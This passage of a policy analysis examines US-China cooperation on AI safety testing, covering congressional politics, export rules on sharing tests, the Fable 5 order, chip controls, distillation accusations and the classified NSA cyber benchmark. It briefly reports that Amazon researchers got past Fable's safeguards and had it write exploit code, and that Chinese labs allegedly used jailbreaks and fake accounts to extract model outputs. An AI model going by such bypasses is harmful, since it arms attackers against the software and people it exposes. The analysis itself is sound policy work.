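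The Trump administration has been more cautious than the two chairmen. Reuters reported that it was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because this was less likely than new restrictions to anger Beijing. A piece published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring them. It calls for more evidence about the risks and for direct government action to "degrade China's AI developers". Contact with Chinese testers would help gather that evidence, but trying to weaken the developers would make such contact very hard to arrange, because the testers would work for or alongside them.

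### The case against engagement

Critics of safety talks fear that the talks will slow only the United States. On 10 November, Moolenaar said the Communist Party would love "dialogue dialogue dialogue" while it went on with its own plans. He thought it good that Trump was building a relationship with Xi but advised Trump that he did not need a deal (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation*, 2026). The Heritage Foundation's Andrew Harding made a related argument before the September summit, warning in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) that a stable relationship could hold back American responses while Chinese pressure continued.

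There is some evidence for this objection. If the administration did prefer a disclosure rule to a ban partly to avoid offending Beijing, the wish for good relations was already affecting American policy on Chinese AI. But the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so talks do not always prevent tough measures. The objection also depends on what the two sides discuss. An agreement to pause development would slow American companies and might not slow Chinese ones if China cheated. A meeting to compare ways of scoring a cyberattack exercise would take a few officials' time without delaying any model.

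Critics' second fear is that talks would pass American knowledge to China. Hawley's bill rests on this premise, and the joint report strengthens it by describing how much Chinese developers have already learned from American models. The critics are right about some material, because a detailed test can help a developer train the ability it measures.

However, much of what testers would discuss at a first meeting is already public, including the American centre's draft guide to measuring uplift and Inspect, the British testing software that the centre uses. Americans could also learn from the Chinese side. Ordinary tests may miss how Chinese models behave, according to the joint report, and the people who know most about those models are in China. An exchange limited to published methods would give Chinese testers little they could not already download, but Americans would also gain little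 unless the Chinese side explained how it applied its own methods.

Harding gives the most concrete evidence for a third premise, that Beijing does not keep its word. Four months after the May summit, China had been slow to buy the farm products it had promised, and its soybean purchases had picked up only in the previous few weeks. A deal for Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. Harding therefore advised officials to be sceptical of any AI guardrails that the United States could not verify or enforce. Some Democrats share this distrust. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused China of breaking "nearly every trade promise it has made", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

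Trade promises are an imperfect guide to how China would treat an arrangement on testing. Harding cites a report that China hesitated over the Boeing deal because it feared that Washington might later cut off support for the aircraft, a worry about American reliability. A government may also break a promise to buy soybeans because the purchase costs money, yet keep one to warn of a runaway AI system because it wants warnings in return, though nobody should assume that it would. The senators who favour an agreement asked the two governments to discuss technical ways to check compliance rather than rely on trust, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached nuclear agreements that both could verify.

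The nuclear comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because AI models are harder for inspectors to count than missiles. A developer can copy a model in minutes and run it in a data centre that no inspector has seen. In testing, this verification problem applies mainly to closed American models. China cannot check their scores by repeating the tests, so it too has reason to worry about the other side's honesty.

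The fear of slowing down is mostly a reason to oppose a pause or a shared limit on releases. The fear of leaks is mostly a reason to oppose sharing secret tests or access, and the fear of cheating is mostly a reason to oppose relying on results that the other side cannot check. A critic could hold all three fears and still let American and Chinese testers run a public test on the same open-weight model. Moolenaar might reply that even this would let Beijing present the meeting as progress, and a small exchange could have that effect if officials overstated its significance.

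### What Democrats asked for

On 18 September 2026, a week before the summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in favour of a sustained dialogue with China on AI risks. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the letter. All three are ranking members, the senior members of the minority party, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee or its subcommittees. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they wanted officials to seek:

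- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety
- a permanent crisis channel, which would also carry reports of unusual events
- ways to stop advanced AI abilities from spreading to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

The fourth aim comes closest to cooperation in testing, because researchers who met regularly would probably compare how they measure dangerous abilities. The third aim addresses a danger that also worries the Republican chairmen. In their joint report, Moolenaar and Garbarino cite attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used a hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen see this as a reason to keep Chinese models out of American systems. But a ban in the United States would not have protected the South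 Korean institutions, so the attacks could equally be a reason to tell Chinese developers which safeguards failed.

The senators' letter of 23 September, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further and called for a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use frontier models. The signers wanted the talks to cover "standards needed for development and testing processes", the monitoring of models and human control over autonomous systems, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They did not want domestic safeguards to wait for an agreement with Beijing, and they admitted they did not know how consistently China applied its own testing rules.

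Outside Congress, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, supported a similar agenda. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

Trump accepted part of this programme. The summit produced an incident channel much like the one the House Democrats had requested. Bessent proposed it only two days after their letter, however, so there is little reason to think they gave him the idea. Trump has not accepted common standards or a pause, either of which could delay American companies' releases.

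No Republican signed either letter, but some have defended the broader diplomacy. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump and Xi for working constructively and mentioned Bessent's discussions with He Lifeng on trade, AI and Iran, IANS reported. Daines also warned that the United States must keep leading in AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, other Republicans described Trump's diplomacy as an effort to avoid war, according to Bennett (2026), in *Dems express 'points of anxiety' over Trump's summit with Putin and Xi*. These statements show that prominent Republicans will tolerate talks that include AI, but not that they support exchanging test methods, which none of them mentioned.

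Republican tolerance may also depend on who is president. Trump's allies have strong reasons to defend his meetings with Xi, and would have fewer reasons to defend a Democrat's. Frank Wolf wrote his ban on cooperation during Barack Obama's presidency, and in late 2024 some members of Congress asked the Biden administration to stop negotiating the science agreement. Democrats can be partisan too. Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" the same week that 17 of his colleagues asked Trump to reach an AI agreement with China.

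The parties agree much more on competition. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country must not let China gain a technological edge. Officials could more easily defend an exchange of test methods before such a committee if they could show that it made American models safer without improving Chinese ones.

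### The 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). By 22 November they had secured at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). An early count on election night gave them 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026).

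The result is poor evidence of public opinion on AI talks with China. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats, campaigned mainly on everyday costs and the influence of wealthy donors, Newsroom America reported. Even a single poll question on "cooperation with China on AI" would be hard to interpret, because a voter might want the two governments to warn each other of accidents but oppose giving Chinese testers access to an American model.

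The elections will more directly affect who runs the committees. Moolenaar and Garbarino will lose their chairmanships when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, because the majority party holds those posts. If Democrats follow the custom of promoting ranking members, Meeks will chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Maria Cantwell, who signed the senators' letter, will chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. When she last held that post, in 2024, she advanced a bipartisan package of AI safety bills. As chair again, she could summon the head of the testing centre to explain why it was not comparing methods with China. A Republican chair might have challenged the centre for making such comparisons.

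Democrats will find it harder to change the law. If Trump vetoed a bill requiring the centre to work with foreign testers, including Chinese ones, supporters would need 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes to override him, assuming every member voted. On these counts, Democrats would need 32 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators to join them. They could put the requirement in a spending bill that Trump wanted to sign for other reasons, but may prefer to use that leverage on issues their voters care about more.

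A Democratic majority could also make talks harder for Trump. The change of control sets up a clash with his administration over oversight, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026). Democrats who support an AI dialogue may still investigate what Trump offered Xi in return, especially if they suspect he relaxed chip controls. Officials who expect such an inquiry might avoid putting anything ambitious in writing.

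The Select Committee will expire with the present House unless the new majority renews it. In November Moolenaar said the majority's leaders decide whether to include a select committee in the rules each new House adopts, and that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader and likely next Speaker, had strongly supported this one since it began. Jeffries will probably keep it, because closing it would invite the charge that Democrats are soft on China. A Democratic chair might spend more time on chip sales and the recent turmoil at Nvidia, and less on companies that use Chinese models. Whoever leads the committee will have the same power to ask American testers for their correspondence with Beijing.

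## Export controls: a legal limit on sharing and a bargaining chip

Congress can ask American testers what they have told Beijing, and export law restricts what they may share. Giving technical information to a foreign laboratory can count as an export even if nothing physical leaves the country. Export controls also affect cooperation indirectly. The best-known controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and both governments bargain over those restrictions.

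### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern what Americans may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, make or use an item. Instructions for building a tool that breaks into computers could count as technology, and so could parts of a test in which an AI model tries to build one.

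US export controls exempt published information. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) counts unclassified technology or software as published once the public can obtain it and pass it on freely, for example from an open website. The exemption also covers a draft that an author sends to a foreign co-author or reviewer, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. An American and a Chinese researcher could therefore write a paper on test methods together without a licence. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) contains a similar exemption, which also requires an intention to publish. Neither exemption covers a test that its owner keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on it.

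E-mailing information abroad counts as an export unless the information is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American who explains a controlled method to a visiting Chinese official in Washington may therefore need a licence, as if the meeting were in Shanghai.

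Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the information is, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS's list of controlled items includes technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly, programs that get past a computer's defences. The entry excludes information exchanged to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack, so many warnings sent through the new incident channel should not need a licence. Unlisted information can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List, the use is military, or BIS has told the exporter in writing to apply for one.

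The list no longer has an entry for model weights. The Biden administration added one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. A new rule deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports of closed weights can still be restricted, because BIS can require a licence for a particular model by letter, and separate restrictions apply to recipients on the Entity List.

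The Entity List rules out some of the most obvious Chinese partners. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that belongs to CnAISDA and has hosted international meetings on AI safety. BIS accused BAAI and a related company of developing large AI models and chips for defence purposes (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). Exporters need a licence to send BAAI anything subject to the regulations, and BIS presumes that it will refuse one. In January 2025, under Biden, BIS had listed several companies belonging to Zhipu, now known as Z.ai (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

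The list restricts what Americans send to these organisations but does not stop them from using what the organisations publish, so the testing centre at NIST could download and examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If the centre wanted to send Z.ai an unpublished report on repairing the model's safeguards, it would first have to work out whether the report needed a licence.

### Sending one test to China

Suppose an American tester at a private research group wants to e-mail an unpublished cyberattack exercise and its results to a colleague in Beijing. The files contain a description of the tasks and scoring, instructions for the underlying attack, a model's score, and a full log of the model's actions. The table shows how export controls probably apply to each item, assuming that the colleague's work is civilian and that BIS has sent the tester no special instructions.

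| What the tester sends | Licence for an unlisted Chinese laboratory? | Licence for BAAI? |
|---|---|---|
| A test that is already public | No | No |
| A draft paper for a co-author, intended for publication | No | No |
| An unpublished description of tasks and scoring | Probably not | Probably, and BIS would presume refusal |
| Unpublished instructions for building a working attack | Probably | Yes, and BIS would presume refusal |
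| A bare score, such as 25 of 30 steps | Probably not | Probably not |
| A full log of a successful attack | Possibly, if it shows how to build the attack | Probably, for the same reason |

The score is the easiest to send because it gives the recipient little help in building or using anything. The log is riskier, since it could include a working attack. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model's answers can count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working attack could meet that definition. But if the tester removes the attack, the Chinese colleague has less evidence for checking the score.

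The tester's employer would normally have a lawyer classify each file and could ask BIS for a ruling in doubtful cases. If a file needs a licence, BIS handles the application and the Defense, State and Energy Departments can review it. A disagreement among the agencies can go up to the president. The tester could avoid the licence by publishing the exercise, but the next model might then learn the answers in training.

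Government testers may also be able to use a licence exception that lets federal agencies export items to carry out lawful programmes with foreign governments. If the president approved such a programme, staff from the NIST centre could probably explain an unclassified method to Chinese officials. They would still have trouble including BAAI, because its listing also limits the use of most licence exceptions.

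BIS already allows one kind of technical cooperation with organisations on its Entity List. In 2020 it let American companies share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for work on technical standards, and in 2022 it extended this to other listed organisations. It acted because companies had been leaving standards meetings for fear of breaking the law, which risked giving Huawei more influence there. American and Chinese testers might be able to use this provision to write a public standard for testing AI models, but it would not cover a private exchange of secret tests.

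### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to the mere use of an AI model. It told Anthropic that no foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without American permission. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the department's action an unprecedented use of export control laws.

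The order came in an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public notice. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered people from every foreign country. Even a British tester would have needed permission.

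It is unclear whether the law allowed this. The regulations treat a transfer to a foreign person in the United States as an export only if it releases the underlying technology. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights or the source code. BIS has said that the theoretical possibility of access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

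The Commerce Department's best reply would be that users can obtain much of the model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with recovering source code from a finished program, which is difficult but possible. The comparison weakens the department's case because the rule on deemed exports leaves out finished programs anyway. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, though he too doubted that remote use of a model was clearly an export. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

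The facts were also disputed. Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks described the result as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the check on Kimi, whose weights are public. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and it reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

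The order is no longer in force. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic continued to consult the government about who could use Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

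BIS could reimpose the controls by sending another letter, whether or not Lutnick's letter provided for this. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that the letter allowed the controls to return if "circumstances change", though the site is a weak source for its wording. A Chinese laboratory that spent months negotiating access to a closed American model could lose that access in an afternoon, and so could UK AISI. Published methods would be a safer basis for a long programme of joint tests.

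### Trading chips for minerals

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but the Trump administration has repeatedly changed how strict the limits are. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales there. In June Bessent told Congress that the United States was not trading chips for rare earths, the metals American manufacturers need for magnets. A month later the administration said it would let H20 sales resume, and Lutnick linked the decision to the deal on magnets.

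The administration made a clearer trade that autumn. On 30 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Nine days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its measure for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since prolonged the American suspension until 10 January 2027. According to Ng, the trade truce runs to the same date, which suggests that the administration is still using the rule to bargain. If the suspension ends, American testers will have to check who owns a Chinese partner as well as whether it is listed.

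In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews each licence application for such chips individually instead of presuming it will refuse. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Beijing had its own reservations about the H200 and slowed purchases, which shows that it did not consider access to every chip worth a concession in return.

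The administration tightened controls again on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those countries do not need a licence if they report their shipments.

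The rule probably does not stop a Chinese tester from renting a few servers in Malaysia to run an open-weight model. It applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Testing a model takes far fewer. But the threshold appears to apply to a data centre's Chinese business as a whole, so an operator close to the limit might turn away a small testing group.

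The November rule also brought chip policy and the AI dialogue closer together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that another department wrote their rules. Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN. Whatever the statement's purpose, Chinese officials now know that the department leading the AI safety talks also wrote the latest limits on their country's computing power.

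### How each side treats the link

Beijing's public statements link export controls to cooperation on AI. After the 2024 Geneva talks, Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. In November 2026 its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes him saying that the new US chip rule ran counter to "common understandings between the two countries". By that reasoning, an official could blame American chip policy for the failure of any later agreement, including one on testing.

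Beijing has been more flexible in practice. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen two days after Guo's protest and asked for closer coordination on AI risks. In September, the two sides had kept chips out of the talks in New York and still agreed on a dialogue. Chinese leaders may have decided that safety talks are useful to them whatever happens with chip controls, or they may be waiting to bring up chips once the talks produce something Washington wants. Nobody will know which until the United States asks China for something it would be reluctant to share, such as the results of tests on an unreleased model.

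No public evidence shows that American officials have offered chips in exchange for cooperation on safety, though they have relaxed technology controls in exchange for rare earths and a trade truce. The difference is understandable, because factories stop work without rare-earth magnets and officials can count the magnets that arrive. The benefits of exchanging test methods would be harder to measure, and China could supply poor information without anyone noticing for some time. Chips are also hard to take back once sold, so the United States could give them up and still not get the cooperation.

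George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. This supports starting with public test methods. If the first exchange were worth little to either side, Beijing could hardly demand a chip licence in return.

### Chip bills and the Nvidia inquiry

Congress has become another reason not to trade away export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide bipartisan margin, though the Senate had not passed it when Rozenshtein wrote in June. The bill would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. It would matter for testing as well as chips because it could give the Commerce Department the clear authority over remote use that it may have lacked in the Fable case. A Chinese tester's access to a controlled model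 would then need a licence even if the model never left an American server.

Two other bills address chip sales directly. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the 2026 defence act, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can review arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress. Democrats pressed Trump for tighter chip controls in September, so the new majority is likely to take up similar proposals.

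The inquiry into Nvidia has made it politically riskier to seem lenient. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider search for companies that divert chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), reporters found in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed and whom some suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) notes that Beijing denied she was a spy.

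Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted that the scandal would "be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed". Congress was also looking into the scandal, and Stan reports that Huang agreed to answer questions from three House committees behind closed doors on 1 December.

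The scandal probably hastened a rule that the administration already wanted. The timing suggests that the scandal affected policy, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to it. The Straits Times article describes a department "scrambling" to look tough. But the idea was older, as the title of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows, and Trump often acts against Chinese technology before he meets Xi.

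The inquiry matters to testers even though it does not concern AI safety. Suppose BIS received an application to send BAAI an unpublished cyber test. To approve it, an official would have to overcome a presumption of refusal, then defend the licence to a Congress that is already looking into Nvidia. The official would face no penalty for refusing. Lutnick, whose department houses both the licensing office and the testing centre, would have the same incentive to refuse.

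### Whether controls and cooperation can coexist

Chip controls have not prevented talks between the US and China. The Geneva meeting, the September dialogue and the Shenzhen summit all took place while the controls were in force, and the summit came three days after the administration tightened them. Critics can still argue that the controls make cooperation impossible, since China will not help a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry. Their argument is stronger for joint testing, which has not happened. The Entity List excludes some of the Chinese laboratories best placed to take part, and Beijing would have reason to resent an invitation that left out BAAI.

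Supporters of the controls can argue the opposite, that controls make cooperation safer. If China has fewer advanced chips, it will be slower to turn what it learns from an American test into a stronger model. The controls would then protect the American lead, so American officials could share more and testers would not need to keep every method secret. The administration's reasons for the November rule fit this argument. BIS warns that computing power could help China train AI for cyber-espionage and weapons of mass destruction, two dangers that testers also measure.

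That argument depends on the controls working. The inquiry into smuggling and the need for a rule on remote access both suggest that Chinese companies have found ways around them. The argument also applies better to some tests than to others. A developer needs a lot of computing power to train a model on thousands of biology questions. But a person can read a description of a new attack and use it on an ordinary laptop, so chip controls would not make leaking that description any safer.

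Export controls and cooperation on safety testing can coexist if the exchange is limited to published methods, bare scores and tests on open-weight models. American and Chinese testers could start on these now without BIS approval. To allow wider exchange, BIS could write an exemption for named safety tests, as it did for standards, or the government could remove a partner such as BAAI from the Entity List.

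Removing an organisation from the list is harder than adding one, because a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. The Defense Department alone could therefore keep BAAI on the list unless the president overruled it.

Some controls have lasted only weeks, and BIS can usually change them without the public notice and comment required for other agencies' rules. But the policy of restricting China's access to advanced computing is much more durable. It began under Biden, and Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new rules from the last weeks of his administration and the first weeks of Trump's. The two presidents also each listed a leading Chinese AI laboratory, within about two months of each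 other. A later president who wanted joint tests would probably have to arrange them around these controls, at least at first.

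## American fears of theft and disclosure

Export rules allow some exchanges with Chinese testers, but an official who wanted one would still have to explain what China might learn from it. That became harder in 2026, when American companies and the White House accused Chinese developers of copying American models on a large scale and the government classified its main test of AI's cyber abilities.

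### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer writes many prompts about a skill the student should learn, such as programming, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The developer then throws out the bad answers, for instance programs that do not run, and trains the student to produce the rest.

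For each word of an answer, training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher chose. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty from 2.3 to 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student can pick up much of the teacher's skill, although the student's developer never sees the teacher's weights.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when a competitor distils their models, because the competitor benefits from expensive research for little more than the cost of querying the model.

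David Sacks said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to members of Congress, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, according to Newsday. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reports. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most of the accounts may not have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic's case depends on signs that the accounts were coordinated, which outsiders cannot check without its records.

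On 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing, the White House took up the accusation that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to the heads of government departments about the campaigns. According to Asia Times, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks to extract proprietary information. He also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

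Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies and help coordinate their defences. A day earlier, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

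Most of the evidence is in company logs and government files, so outsiders have to judge it largely by who presents it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from sanctions, but they compete with each other too, and both made the accusation. The NSA, which publicly joined the accusation in September, has its own ways of finding out what Chinese companies do, though it may have relied partly on the American companies' data.

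Beijing called the September charge groundless. During *Nature*'s review of DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model, published in September 2025, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which can contain text written by other AI systems. Their reply does not address Anthropic's figures.

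If the distillation happened as Anthropic describes, the Chinese companies did it by posing as ordinary customers. Keeping Chinese testers away from American models would therefore do little to stop it, and a few named visitors would be easier to watch than 24,000 false accounts. Still, an official who approved a testing visit would have to explain why the government was offering China access to American models after accusing Chinese companies of stealing that access.

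Traditional espionage adds to the suspicion. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. The case gives security officials a reason to limit what any outsider can see, although a visiting tester would have far less access than an employee.

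### The move to classified tests

Trump set up the classified benchmark in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, were given 60 days to develop a way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to set a threshold for concern.

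The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, advises on the design of this system but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) had reported in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, and that the administration seemed to prefer the spy agencies. The Treasury's role is also awkward, because it helps develop the secret benchmark and leads the talks with China. Secretary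 Bessent should therefore know what he cannot offer, but his Chinese counterparts may wonder what he is leaving out.

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Officials went through the framework with leading AI companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

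Little information is available about progress since then. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Protect Democracy, which published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued for the framework and related records on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they gave the public very little information. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

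There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of cyberattack skills could show criminals how to improve their own systems. The argument is weaker for the framework, since knowing the length of a review or the rules for choosing partners would not help anyone break into a network.

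Critics in the United States mainly worry about mistakes and favouritism. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers cannot see or contest the benchmark the NSA applies to them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that Pentagon-funded research centres check the assessments. That might reassure American developers, but Chinese officials would hardly consider those centres independent.

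### Comparing a secret threshold with a foreign one

Suppose American officials worry when a model completes 20 of the 30 steps in their attack exercise, and Chinese officials worry when it completes 15 of the 25 in theirs. The Chinese threshold looks stricter because it is lower, at 60 per cent against 67, but it may not be if the American network is easier to break into. A model might then complete 20 steps in the American exercise and only ten in the Chinese one, reaching the American threshold but not the Chinese. To know which threshold is stricter, each side would need to know the other's tasks, tools and number of attempts, details that the United States classifies.

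The two sides could instead run both tests on the same public models and tell each other only which ones crossed the threshold. Those answers would soon reveal the American threshold. If testers rank 15 models by cyber ability, there are 16 places where the threshold could fall. Asking about the eighth model would halve the possibilities, and three more questions would locate it exactly. China would then know roughly how strong an attacker has to be before the NSA worries.

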